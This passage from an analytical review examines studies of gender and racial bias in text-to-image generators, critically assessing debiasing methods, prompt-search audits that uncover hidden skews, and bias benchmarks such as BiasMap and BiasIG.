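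Changing the prompt can narrow the gap, but it sometimes reverses it. Wan and Chang added a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone could hold either role, regardless of gender. For the ten most stereotyped jobs, the score fell from 92 to 26. For senior and junior roles, it went from 19 to −11, meaning that women were now more likely than men to be shown in charge.

Wan and Chang's own method, FairCritic, uses a language model that can read pictures to inspect several pictures from the same prompt, look for a stereotype and write instructions for the next attempt. One round reduced the score from 47 to 2 for occupations and from 19 to 5 for rank. So a developer can remove this association, at least when someone thinks to look for it. Wan and Chang didn't measure whether the women who became chief executives dressed or posed like the men.

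### Debiasing each person separately

Most debiasing methods apply one correction to the whole picture, which causes problems when the picture contains several people. Suppose a user requests ten pictures of three nurses. If five each show three white women and the other five each show three black men, the totals are balanced, but everyone within a picture has the same race and gender.

In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) found that their earlier method, Embedding Arithmetic, has this effect, and proposed a way to avoid it. The generator starts the picture as usual. After a few steps, a small program uses the generator's internal activity to locate each person. The new method then assigns each person a gender and race at random and steers only that person's part of the picture towards the assigned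 group.

They tested this on two models with 30 occupations and two to four people per picture, generating 4,500 pictures for each method on each model. These are the results for FLUX.1-Dev. Diversity within a picture is 1 if everyone has a different combination of race and gender, and 0 if everyone has the same one. Imbalance is 0 if the groups are equally common across all the pictures, and 1 if only one group appears.

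| | Diversity within a picture | Racial imbalance overall | Gender imbalance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Embedding Arithmetic | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Steering each person separately | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Embedding Arithmetic nearly eliminated the overall racial imbalance, but it made the people within each picture more alike than with no intervention. Separate steering produced much more varied groups but reduced the overall imbalance less. Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large followed the same pattern. In a survey with 65 completed sessions, people judged the separately steered pictures more diverse about nine times in ten, whichever method was the comparison.

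Gender balance improved much less than racial balance on FLUX. At an imbalance of 0.50, one gender still made up 75% of the people, down from 80% without debiasing. The method also ignores what the user asked for, so a request for four male doctors may produce women.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön deliberately leave occupational cues such as clothing and background alone. This could help break the link between gender and role, because the program assigns genders at random after the layout has started to form. But this works only if the steering succeeds, and the 75% figure suggests it often fails for gender. The prompts also gave everyone in a picture the same occupation, so the experiment can't show who would be drawn as the chief executive and who as the assistant.

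### Clothing and setting before and after treatment

A later paper by Shukla and colleagues, *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), has the most direct before-and-after test of clothing and setting. They used ITI-GEN, the method that learns from reference photographs, to debias Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 26 occupations, balancing eight features one at a time: gender, age, ethnicity, disability, body type, clothing, emotion and setting. They then used another AI model to answer multiple-choice questions about each picture, such as whether the clothes were formal or the person was indoors. In 29.4% of cases, balancing one feature made another less varied.

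That percentage is hard to interpret. It counts every drop in variety, however small, and chance alone can produce small drops when each prompt has only a few dozen pictures. The labels are also imperfect. Shukla and colleagues checked a related measure and found that getting 5% of the answers wrong changed their scores by about 10%.

A more basic problem is that Shukla and colleagues measured variety across all the pictures together, which can improve while the gap between men and women stays the same. In the invented example, balancing the executives reduced the share with a commanding pose from 76% to 60%. That is closer to an even split, so it would count as an improvement on their measure, but men would still have the commanding pose twice as often as women.

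No published study seems to report how often men and women each have a particular pose, outfit or setting before and after balancing. Papers on debiasing methods more often show a few examples. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents chief executives debiased for age, firefighters for race and nurses for gender, and reports that their clothing, background and pose stay the same. This would be good news if it happened every time, because changing a man to a woman would leave the suit and chair in the picture unchanged. But the pictures were selected, so they show only that the method can preserve a scene, not how often it does.

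Other methods do change the scene. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a successful man pictured with his house. When two earlier methods, one of them UCE, changed the man's race, they also changed the house, which could introduce a stereotype about wealth that wasn't in the original picture.

Debiasing can also remove the cues that identify a job. *How Bias Binds* (2025) tested several methods on prompts that combine a person with something else, such as an assistant in an orange hat. One method often produced people with no recognisable sign of their profession, while others typically marked doctors with a stethoscope. If nothing in a picture shows that a woman is a doctor, the picture adds to the count of women but does little to weaken the stereotype.

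A debiasing method that preserves everything outside its target will also preserve the stereotypes there. *LightFair* (2025) debiased two versions of Stable Diffusion and tested them on general prompts that weren't necessarily about occupations. The pictures were almost identical to those from the original models, and the paper counts this as a success because debiasing hadn't damaged the models' other abilities. But if the original model usually shows a man fixing the car, a debiased model that produces nearly the same pictures will usually show a man too.

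## Does a balanced model return to the stereotype when the prompt hints at it?

If a balanced generator still puts men behind the desk more often than women, asking for a desk should produce mostly men. In the invented set of chief executives after balancing, 40 men and 15 women are behind the desk, and 10 men and 35 women hold the notepad. If the generator responds to prompts as if it were choosing among those pictures, about 73% of the results for "a chief executive behind a desk" will show men (40 of 55), compared with 22% for "a chief executive holding a notepad" (10 of 45). Neither prompt mentions gender, and the plain prompt still gives equal numbers of men and women. The desk serves as a proxy for gender, like the hobby on a job application that leaves out the applicant's group.

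The size of this effect should depend on how the developer balanced the model. If a program adds "male" or "female" to prompts at random, the desk shouldn't matter, as long as the program recognises the prompt and the generator follows the added word. Fine-tuning equalises the groups for the prompts used in training, but that balance may not carry over to other prompts.

### Searching for prompts that tip the balance

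Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, tested two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one towards a target mix of people, and the other used DiffLens, which adjusts the generator's internal features. The paper's method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, looks for prompts that seem neutral but produce mostly men or mostly women.

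A language model writes each prompt a piece at a time, with instructions not to mention gender. At each step it offers about 100 possible continuations. The program tries each one on ten half-finished pictures, and simple classifiers use the image generator's internal activity to estimate the chance that the person will be a man. The program keeps the ten continuations with the highest scores and repeats the process. The score is

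log(probability of the text) + *λ* × log(average chance of a man)

The first part favours natural wording, and *λ* (lambda) sets how much weight gender gets. Suppose one continuation gives an 85% chance of a man and another gives 90%. At a *λ* of 10, the program picks the second unless the first's wording is more than 1.8 times as likely. At 100, the first's wording would have to be about 300 times as likely to be picked, so the prompts can become rather odd.

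Plitsis and colleagues compared these searched prompts with three other kinds. Standard prompts name a job and ask for the person's face. Plain machine-written prompts come from the same language model without the search. For the third kind, the researchers told the language model to hint at a gender while appearing neutral, but gave it no information from the image generator. They removed prompts that revealed the gender, including 10% to 22% of those from the strongest search, and made ten pictures from each of the rest.

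| | Original model | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, standard prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Men, plain machine-written prompts | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Men, prompts told to hint at men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Men, prompts searched for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |
| Women, standard prompts | 47% | 51% | 69% |
| Women, plain machine-written prompts | 27% | 36% | 56% |
| Women, prompts told to hint at women | 46% | 41% | 65% |
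| Women, prompts searched for women | 66% | 42% | 71% |

The fine-tuned model looked balanced with standard prompts, but prompts found by a search gave 76% men. A language model using the usual stereotypes, with no access to the image generator, produced prompts that gave 73% men, so finding such prompts doesn't take a sophisticated search. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points.

The original model's average of 53% is misleading because, as Plitsis and colleagues explain, the standard list includes jobs with strong skews in both directions, which cancel out. They attribute the fine-tuned model's 49% to real debiasing, but the average alone can't show this.

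The mix of jobs also makes the 76% harder to interpret. The search could change the job as well as the details, so it may have found more men partly by choosing mechanics over librarians. A fairer test of hints would keep the job the same. Plitsis and colleagues did this for six jobs, but apparently only with the original model. For nurses, the search raised the share of men from 40% to 61%, or the share of women from 52% to 87%. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

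Two of their example prompts are similar to the invented notepad example. Both describe a medical professional in a lab coat in a modern hospital. Men appeared in 67% of the pictures when the person held a stethoscope, compared with 30% when the person held a clipboard. There were only about ten pictures for each prompt, so the difference could be due to chance.

In the paper's sample pictures from the fine-tuned model, a "bespectacled scientist" among beakers and complex equipment was a man every time, and a "futuristic lab scientist" in a lab coat and goggles was a woman. The model therefore responds to prompt details even when the job is the same, but these examples don't show how strongly it does so on average.

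### Weaker results for women

The search for women was much less successful on the fine-tuned model. It produced 42% women, which is below the 51% from standard prompts and not clearly above the 36% from plain machine-written ones. Plitsis and colleagues suggest that the search is harder when it works against a model's tendency to generate men. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original model had a stronger tendency to generate men, yet the search raised its share of women from 27% to 66%.

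Fine-tuning may have weakened the link between feminine hints and women more than the link between masculine hints and men. Or the search may have missed prompts that would have worked, since failing to find a skewed prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

The searched prompts are also not typical of what people type. GPT-5 gave prompts from the strongest search a plausibility rating of 2.6, and gave both the standard and the plain machine-written prompts 3.8. The filter may have missed some obvious hints, since one published example describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being". The 59% from plain machine-written prompts is probably a better guide to everyday use than the 76%.

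### Race

The classifier sorted people into four racial groups, so an even split would be 25% each. Its "white" group also included Middle Eastern and Latino people.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, standard prompts | 77% | 28% | 46% |
| White, plain machine-written prompts | 76% | 48% | 59% |
| White, prompts searched for white people | 82% | 40% | 60% |
| Black, standard prompts | 10% | 23% | 40% |
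| Black, plain machine-written prompts | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| Black, prompts searched for black people | 27% | 19% | 24% |

With standard prompts, the fine-tuned model was close to an even split. With plain machine-written prompts, the share of white people rose to 48% and the share of black people fell to 13%. The search aimed at producing images of white people gave them a lower share, 40%, than the plain machine-written prompts did.

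Hints therefore don't explain the loss of racial balance well. The loss happened as soon as the prompts departed from the standard wording, even though nobody was trying to suggest a race. Some of the debiasing seems to have applied only to short prompts that name a job and ask for a face. A user who writes an ordinary descriptive sentence could lose the balance without hinting at anything.

### A pink hat, a scarf and a briefcase

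*How Bias Binds* tested a simpler kind of hint. Its prompts named a job and added a piece of clothing or an object, such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". The study covered 36 jobs with known gender biases and again used Stable Diffusion 1.5. On its scale, 0 is an even split between men and women, and values close to 1 mean almost everyone has the same gender.

| | Chief executive | Chief executive with clothing or object | Average | Average with clothing or object |
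|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SelfDisc | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| DGDebias | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Context-bias control | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

DGDebias, which steers each picture towards a target mix as it forms, produced almost equal numbers of male and female chief executives. Adding clothing or an object to the prompt undid most of that improvement. Similarly, with SelfDisc, which steers the generator's internal features, the imbalance among mechanics rose from 0.09 to 0.42.

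The averages barely changed, because neither method had done much for most jobs. Added details could bring back a skew only where debiasing had removed one. They could also reduce a skew. In the model without debiasing, adding details to the prompt lowered the imbalance for nurses from 0.97 to 0.63. Adding a briefcase made secretaries less skewed towards women, but adding a scarf raised the imbalance for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9.

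FairQueue, which adds learned material to the prompt, stayed balanced throughout, so context doesn't bring the stereotype back with every method. But its pictures matched the prompts much less well than the original model's did, so it may have stayed balanced partly because it ignored details such as the pink hat.

Context-bias control, the study's own method, kept the gender balance and most of the match between image and prompt. It removes the part of a word's embedding that points towards a gender, then adds back a controlled amount as the image forms. Removing the link to "woman" from either "an assistant" or "a pink hat" produced a person with male features, but removing it from both produced a hat with nobody wearing it. This is probably because the direction for "woman" also contains much of the model's general information about people.

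Some changes of context have little effect on the gender of the people shown. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested 92 jobs in related and unrelated settings, using 66,240 pictures from four models that had not been debiased. Among its main examples, nurses were women in 99% of pictures and mechanics were men in at least 94%, with little change between settings.

This is consistent with the other results. When a model depicts 99% of nurses as women, a feminine hint can barely raise that share, and a weak masculine hint may not outweigh the job title. A balanced model no longer has that strong default, so the same hint can change the result more.

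It is sometimes fair for a hint to change the result. More women than men may wear pink hats, and a model that reflects this isn't necessarily demeaning. It is harder to defend a model that shows more men when the prompt describes a scientist as focused.

### Do the words "nurse" and "gender" affect the same part of the picture?

A model could produce equal numbers of men and women while still associating gender with particular jobs internally. In *BiasMap*, Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that association.

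Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a mechanism called cross-attention to link words to regions of the picture. Adding up these links gives a map of where a word had the most influence, and researchers can calculate the map even for a word that wasn't in the prompt. For a picture of a nurse, BiasMap makes one map for "nurse" and another for "gender". It keeps the strongest 30% of each map and calculates

overlap = area in both maps ÷ area in at least one map

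If the picture has 100 squares, each map covers 30 of them. If two maps share 16 squares, they cover 44 in total, so the overlap is 16 ÷ 44, or 0.36. Two maps placed at random would share about 9 squares, for an overlap of 0.18.

Chakraborty and colleagues made 100 pictures for each of 20 jobs and measured the gap between the groups' shares. A gender gap of 0.59 means that roughly 80% of the pictures show one gender and 20% show the other.

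| | Gender gap | Gender overlap | Race gap | Race overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.59 | 0.363 | 0.82 | 0.414 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 | 0.32 | 0.438 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.17 | 0.358 | 0.58 | 0.403 |
| UCE | 0.25 | 0.352 | 0.35 | 0.411 |
| H-Space | 0.09 | 0.312 | 0.45 | 0.388 |
| BiasMap's own method | 0.48 | 0.215 | 0.38 | 0.250 |
| Fair Diffusion and BiasMap | 0.16 | 0.189 | 0.25 | 0.240 |

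Fair Diffusion cut the gender gap from 0.59 to 0.14, but the overlap rose from 0.363 to 0.393. The increase was small, from about 16 shared squares to 17, but it happened in 19 of the 20 jobs. H-Space, which steers the generator's internal features, lowered both the gap and the overlap.

BiasMap can also steer image generation to push the two maps apart. This cut the overlap to 0.215, not far above the 0.18 expected by chance, but left a gender gap of 0.48, or a split of about 74% to 26%. A method can therefore produce separate maps without equal output, and vice versa. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a model with balanced output can still link gender and profession internally. That may well be true, but it is less clear that the overlap measures this link.

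### What the overlap measures

Every prompt in the BiasMap study asked for "the face of" a worker. In a close-up, most signs that someone is a nurse appear near the signs of their gender, so the two maps may overlap mainly because of the picture's layout rather than the stereotype.

The results for individual jobs support this explanation. Without debiasing, mechanics had a gender gap of 0.88, so about 94% were of one gender, but their overlap was 0.175, no more than chance. Journalists had a gap of 0.02 and an overlap of 0.434. Across all 20 jobs, larger gender gaps went with slightly less overlap (a correlation of about −0.3). If the overlap measured stereotypes, it should at least have been high for mechanics. Chakraborty and colleagues instead treat such mismatches between the gap and the overlap as evidence of bias that the gap misses.

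The appendix compares the map for "race" with the maps for other words, to check that related concepts overlap more. "Ethnicity" had an overlap of 0.40 with "race" and "language" had 0.25, which is encouraging. But in the main results, job titles had an average overlap of 0.414 with "race". "Race" probably isn't more closely related to "chef" or "pilot" than to "ethnicity", so much of the overlap probably comes from both words describing the same person.

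The measure can also miss a stereotype completely. In a picture of a woman with a notepad, the map for "gender" may cover her face while the map for "assistant" covers the notepad. The two maps would barely overlap, even if the model gave the notepad to women every time. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method moved the profession map for an architect from the face to professional markers. That separates the two concepts in the image, but it doesn't show that men and women get the same markers.

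Some of the figures need checking too. The job-by-job results for Fair Diffusion combined with BiasMap average about 0.30 for gender overlap, but the main results report 0.189. The appendix lists identical gender and race gaps for that combination in all 20 jobs, which looks like a copying error. H-Space and DGDebias appear to be the same method, since Chakraborty and colleagues and *How Bias Binds* cite the same source for it. One study found almost equal numbers of men and women, while the other found little improvement on average. The prompts and measures differ, but the discrepancy is large enough to warrant caution about both.

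Cross-attention may also be the wrong place to look. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict details that the prompt left open, such as gender, from different layers of the generator. The classifiers did better after self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, than after cross-attention layers. Steering two to four of the self-attention layers reduced a measure of gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087. If those layers largely determine the gender of the person in the picture, separating the cross-attention maps could easily leave it unchanged.

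BiasMap would also need changes to work on newer models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FairFlow* that generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 process words and picture together, without separate cross-attention layers. Prompts that hint at a group are a more direct test, because they show whether the association changes the pictures.

### How much did debiasing remove?

The results from Bias-Guided Prompt Search allow a rough estimate of how much gender bias fine-tuning removed. With plain machine-written prompts, fine-tuning reduced the share of men from 19 points above an even split to 9, removing about half of the excess. With searched prompts, the excess fell from 41 points to 26, a drop of a little over a third. Standard prompts masked the remaining excess, since they showed no excess of men.

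Telling the language model to hint at men raised their share by 16 points in the original model but by only 2 points with DiffLens. The search raised it by 22 points in the original model and 23 points with DiffLens. DiffLens seems to have removed most of the effect of obvious hints but left less familiar ones about as strong as before. Gonen and Goldberg found something similar in word embeddings.

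Further training may be able to remove the remaining association. Plitsis and colleagues trained one fine-tuned model for 2,000 more steps on prompts from their search, and another for the same number of steps on standard job prompts. The strongest search then raised the share of men from 57% to 71% in the model trained on standard prompts, but only from 45% to 47% in the model trained on searched prompts. This preliminary experiment tested hints towards men and had margins of error of 5 or 6 points. It suggests that training on searched prompts weakened the association itself, because it removed most of the hints' effect as well as lowering the overall share of men.

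## Do debiased generators show discrimination without ignorance?

A flattering or unflattering prompt can hint at a group. Neither "rich" nor "poor" specifies a race, but a generator may show mostly white people for "rich" and mostly black people for "poor". Modeling Languages' *Evaluating representational harms in text to image models* gives an example from Flux Schnell and warns that the generator's pictures could suggest that people with darker skin are more likely to be poor.

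BiasIG measures links of this kind before and after debiasing, and its score moved away from discrimination after debiasing. In the abstract, Luo and colleagues report that debiasing methods show "a persistent tendency toward discrimination rather than mere ignorance", but they don't use "ignorance" in the economists' sense. The sentence is therefore easy to misread as saying that debiasing removes the ignorance and leaves the discrimination.

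### Two meanings of ignorance

BiasIG calls it ignorance when a generator shows too many white people for both "a rich person" and "a poor person", and discrimination when it shows too many for one prompt and too few for the other.

In *BIGbench*, an earlier version of the benchmark, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace the distinction to a 1989 study by the social psychologist Patricia Devine, which divided prejudice into automatic and controlled processes. They interpret these as unconscious neglect of a group and deliberate overemphasis of its link to some idea. Since a picture doesn't show whether anything was deliberate, they define ignorance and discrimination by the mix of people in the output. Neither definition uses Becker's idea of dislike.

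BiasIG uses "ignorance" in almost the opposite sense from economists, who mean a lack of information about the individual. If a generator produces the same people for "rich" and "poor", it ignores the only clue in the prompt, and BiasIG calls that ignorance. If it treats "rich" as a sign that the person is white, it uses the clue to guess something the prompt left out. An economist would attribute that guess to a lack of information, but BiasIG calls the result discrimination.

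### How the benchmark works

BiasIG's 47,040 prompts cover 179 occupations, 11 social relations such as teacher and student, and 12 pairs of opposite characteristics. The pairs include rich and poor, honest and deceitful, friendly and hostile, and diligent and lazy. About nine in ten prompts are explicit prompts, which test whether a generator shows the group the user asked for. The comparison of flattering and unflattering words uses only neutral prompts.

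Luo and colleagues tested eight models, generating eight pictures per prompt. They also applied three debiasing methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5: Fair Diffusion, PreciseDebias and Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning method. An AI model labelled the sex, race and age of the main person in each picture. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 97.9% of the time on a test set of 1,000 pictures.

The implicit bias score compares the mix of people in the pictures with what the benchmark treats as the true mix. It is

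score = (1 + cosine similarity) ÷ 2

where cosine similarity is 1 if the two mixes have the same proportions. The scale is more lenient than it looks. If the true mix is half women, a generator that shows equal numbers scores 100 on the percentage scale that BiasIG uses. One that shows 80% men scores 93, and one that shows only men still scores 85.

A second score, the manifestation factor or η (eta), is meant to show what kind of bias a generator has. It runs from 0 for ignorance to 1 for discrimination and starts at 0.5. For each group and each pair of prompts, the benchmark calculates

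*α* = weight × [(share for "rich" − true share)² + (share for "poor" − true share)²]

It adds *α* to η if one share is above the true share and the other is below it, and subtracts *α* if both are above or both are below.

Suppose the true share of white people is 30% for both prompts and the weight is 1. If we count only white people, three invented generators would score as follows.

| White people for "rich" | White people for "poor" | Calculation | η |
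|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.2² | 0.79 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.5 − 0.5² − 0.4² | 0.09 |
| 35% | 28% | 0.5 + 0.05² + 0.02² | 0.503 |

BiasIG adds up these terms for all groups and pairs, then combines the results for sex, race and age. Luo and colleagues don't state the weights in the paper, but the real weights must be smaller than 1, because counting everyone who isn't white as a second group would give the first generator a score of 1.08.

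An η of 0.5 is ambiguous. Luo and colleagues describe scores near 0.5 as a balance between ignorance and discrimination, but a generator with no bias would also score 0.5. So would one that discriminated on rich and poor and showed equal ignorance on honest and deceitful, because the two would cancel out.

A small change in the images can also change the score a lot. If a generator shows 80% white people for "rich" and 31% for "poor", η is 0.25. If the second figure drops to 29%, η rises to 0.75 and the label changes from ignorance to discrimination.

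### A formula with the signs reversed

*FAIntbench* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced η in a smaller benchmark with 2,654 prompts. The formulas printed there and in BIGbench appear to have their signs reversed. Both add *α* when the two shares miss the true share in the same direction, although η should then go down according to the text beside each formula. As printed, the formula would give the first invented generator 0.21 instead of 0.79.

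BiasIG prints the formula with the signs corrected, but its eight models have exactly the same η scores as in BIGbench. The mistake was therefore probably only in the printed formula, not in the program that calculated the scores. If the program had the same mistake, every score would be on the wrong side of 50%, and the 64.03% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 should be 35.97%, a tendency towards ignorance. Checking the program would show whether it has the mistake.

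### The scores after debiasing

These are Luo and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with η as a percentage. A higher implicit bias score means less bias.

| | Implicit bias score | η |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 86.64 | 64.03 |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 58.34 |
| PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 57.59 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.29 | 55.92 |

All three methods lowered η. The abstract calls the tendency towards discrimination "persistent", which is true only in the sense that η stayed above 50. Later in the paper, Luo and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that debiasing reduced the tendency, which describes the table much better.

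The falls are too large to come from random differences between pictures. In BIGbench, Luo and colleagues measured the untreated model ten times, with 1 to 16 pictures per prompt, and η stayed between 63.95 and 64.15. But repeating the test doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of words, and another 12 pairs might give a different result.

η measures only the effect of flattering and unflattering descriptions, so a low η also doesn't mean that a generator has stopped responding to hints. Fine-tuning had the lowest η, but when Plitsis and colleagues searched for prompts that hint at men, a model debiased by fine-tuning still produced mostly men.

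The debiasing results all come from one old model. Newer generators still have strong defaults. For example, Sambandham and Schön found severe gender skews for carpenters and judges in FLUX before debiasing. They didn't pair flattering with unflattering prompts, so their results can't show whether η would fall in the same way.

### Less bias or a different kind?

η depends on the amount of bias as well as its kind, so the fall in η doesn't show that debiasing changed the kind. η was 14.03 points above 50 without debiasing and 5.92 points above after fine-tuning, which is 42% as much. Since the formula squares each deviation from the true share, shrinking every deviation to about 65% of its size would be enough to produce this fall (0.65² is about 0.42). The corresponding figures are 77% for Fair Diffusion and 74% for PreciseDebias.

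Applying this to the first invented generator would change the share of white people from 80% to 62.5% for "rich" and from 10% to 17% for "poor". Its η would fall from 0.79 to 0.62. The bias would be smaller but of the same kind, because the generator would still over-produce white people for "rich" and under-produce them for "poor".

The higher implicit bias scores suggest that the deviations did shrink. But the overall scores are inconsistent with the detailed results in BIGbench's appendix. Luo and colleagues score occupations, social relations and characteristics separately there, and the overall score should be an average of the three.

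| | Occupations | Social relations | Characteristics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 88.35 | 89.20 | 89.37 | 86.64 |
| Fair Diffusion | 88.21 | 87.53 | 88.48 | 89.18 |
| PreciseDebias | 85.72 | 87.86 | 90.13 | 93.44 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.40 | 85.30 | 90.55 | 92.29 |

The averages and the separate scores can't all be correct, because the untreated model's average is lower than all of its separate scores, and the three debiasing methods' averages are higher than all of theirs. If the separate scores were correct, PreciseDebias would be worse than no debiasing for both occupations and social relations.

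The characteristics matter most here, because the flattering and unflattering pairs come from them. Their scores hardly changed after debiasing. If the characteristic scores are right, the deviations on these prompts barely shrank, and something else must have lowered η. For example, some of the discrimination might have turned into ignorance. If the overall scores are right, smaller deviations could explain most of the fall.

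Fair Diffusion's drop in η to 58 is also odd. If "rich" and "poor" aren't in the method's look-up table, it should leave those prompts alone and η should stay near 64. Luo and colleagues don't explain the drop.

Debiasing reduced the benchmark's measured tendency towards discrimination, but η can't show whether any ignorance remains. A score of 55.92 could come from small deviations that are all discrimination, or from larger ones that include both discrimination and ignorance. Supporting the abstract's contrast between discrimination and "mere ignorance" would require a separate amount for each, but BiasIG reports only the net result.

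### Which shares count as true?

Both scores depend on the true shares. BiasIG uses world population figures for most comparisons and American workforce statistics for sex and age within occupations. Luo and colleagues call these practical proxies rather than universal targets for fairness.

The choice of population figures could also change the kind of bias that η indicates. Suppose a generator shows 80% white people for "rich" and 40% for "poor". If the true share is 30%, both figures are too high and η is 0.24, which suggests ignorance. If the true share is 60%, one is too high and the other too low, and η is 0.58, which suggests discrimination. The 40-percentage-point difference between rich and poor people is the same in both cases, and many viewers would call it a stereotype whatever the population figures are.

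World population figures also give "rich" and "poor" the same true racial mix, although wealth isn't evenly spread across the world. A generator that correctly reproduced the racial mix of the world's rich and poor people could therefore get a high η. Economists would compare this to accurate statistical discrimination. Someone might still object to the pictures, but η doesn't distinguish this generator from one that invents or exaggerates a racial difference between rich and poor.

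The choice of true shares probably helped PreciseDebias too. The method normally adds groups in the proportions of the American population, but for the test Luo and colleagues used world proportions, which are also the benchmark's true shares for race. This is reasonable for testing whether the method can reach a given target, but it means that the method with the best implicit bias score had been given the benchmark's own figures as its target.

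### Cufflinks and make-up

Each BiasIG prompt combines the words that the benchmark compares with a description of a scene, which the language model GPT-4o wrote and people checked by hand. The scenes are meant to make the pictures more varied. The prompts that Luo and colleagues released include rich people who adjust cufflinks or wear suits, attractive people who practise a make-up technique or stand with a designer handbag, and unattractive people who review documents or practise a presentation.

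These scenes contain group-typical cues, so they could shift the gender balance on their own. If a generator shows women in the make-up scene and men in the presentation scene, η will count this as a link between women and attractiveness, even if the word "attractive" had no effect. The published sample shows only prompts that name a race, but BIGbench's description of how Luo and colleagues built the prompts also covers the neutral ones. Using the same scenes for both words in a pair would avoid this problem.

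η also does not depend on how the generator depicts the people it chooses. A generator could match the true shares for every prompt and score a perfect 0.5 while still putting men behind the desk and giving women the notepad. BiasIG's images would be a poor test of bias in clothing, because many of the prompts specify what the person is wearing.

### Can scarce data explain the pattern?

All eight models had an η between 62 and 66. Luo and colleagues argue from this that a shortage of data can't be the only cause of the bias. If a model had simply seen too few pictures of black people, it should under-produce them whether the prompt asks for a rich person or a poor one, and η should be below 50. They conclude that the models have learned links between groups and flattering or unflattering ideas.

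The argument works against the simplest form of the shortage theory, in which one group is rare in every kind of picture. It is weaker if only particular combinations are rare. A training set could contain plenty of black people and plenty of rich people but very few rich black people. A model trained on it could easily generate too few black people for "rich" but not for "poor".

Luo and colleagues themselves use this kind of explanation for another result. When they asked SDXL Turbo for a tennis player, 51% of the people were women, but when they asked for a South Asian tennis player, only 22% were. They suggest that the training data had too few pictures of South Asian women playing sport. If a missing combination can explain that result, it could also explain some of what they call discrimination. Adding pictures of the missing combinations might then reduce η, even if adding pictures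 of the group in general does not.

Their second piece of evidence is PixArt-Σ, which was trained on a much smaller dataset. Its implicit bias score was the lowest of the eight, at 82.35, but its η of 64.85 was similar to the others. This suggests that dataset size doesn't determine η. But dataset size has little bearing on whether a group is scarce, because a small dataset can contain the same proportion of black people as a large one. PixArt-Σ also differs from the other models in its design and training.

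One of the paper's examples doesn't support the argument. For "an attractive person", the five models in the example showed 79% to 100% white people, 65% to 90% women and at least 99% young people. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a link between positive ideas and particular groups. By their own definitions, however, one prompt isn't enough to tell, because a model that gave the same mix for "an ugly person" would be showing ignorance. They don't report results for that second prompt.

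In FAIntbench, Luo and colleagues reported η separately for gender, race and age in seven models. Race had the highest score in six of them, and age had the lowest in all seven. BiasIG gives only one η for each debiasing method, so it isn't clear whether the fall in η came mainly from race, sex or age.

### Ignorance in the economic sense

An economist would ask whether a debiased generator still lacks information about the person, and it mostly does. Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias supply one missing fact by adding a group to the prompt. But "a photo of a female chief executive" still doesn't specify her clothes, her pose or whether she is behind a desk, so the generator has to fill these in from what it learned about women and chief executives.

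After balancing, the generator therefore no longer guesses a person's group, but instead uses the group to guess other details. If it then gives the women notepads, this looks more like discrimination caused by ignorance than discrimination without ignorance.

To find taste-based discrimination, researchers would have to specify the details that the generator might otherwise guess and see whether it still treated the groups differently. BiasIG's neutral prompts vary whether the description is flattering, but not how much it reveals about the same person, so no value of η could show discrimination without ignorance in the economic sense.

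## If an image generator discriminates, whose taste or belief is at work?

Economic models of discrimination include someone who decides, such as an employer or a customer, and who holds the dislike or belief behind the decision. It is less clear who decides that a generated chief executive will be a man. The generator fills in what the prompt leaves out, but it learned how from pictures that people took, captioned and published. Developers often adjust it further using other people's ratings. Viewers also have opinions, which the pictures may change.

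### The generator as a guessing employer

A generator fills the gaps in a prompt much as Phelps's employer guesses an applicant's ability.

| | Employer | Generator with a neutral prompt | Generator with an explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Group and test score | Occupation | Occupation and group |
| Missing | Ability | Group, clothes, pose, setting | Clothes, pose, setting |
| Source of the guess | The group's average | Pictures of that occupation | Pictures of that group in that occupation |

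An employer needs a single estimate for each applicant, whereas a generator makes many pictures from the same prompt. If 75% of engineers are men, the best guess about any one engineer is always a man, but a generator with an accurate "belief" about engineers would show women a quarter of the time. A generator that exaggerates the share of men has an inaccurate one. Accuracy could be measured against the shares in the training pictures or in the workforce, which can differ a lot.

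### Does the generator exaggerate its training data?

In Smith and colleagues' example, women appear in a quarter of the training pictures of engineers but a tenth of the generated ones. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports the same figures and gives a less obvious explanation than exaggeration.

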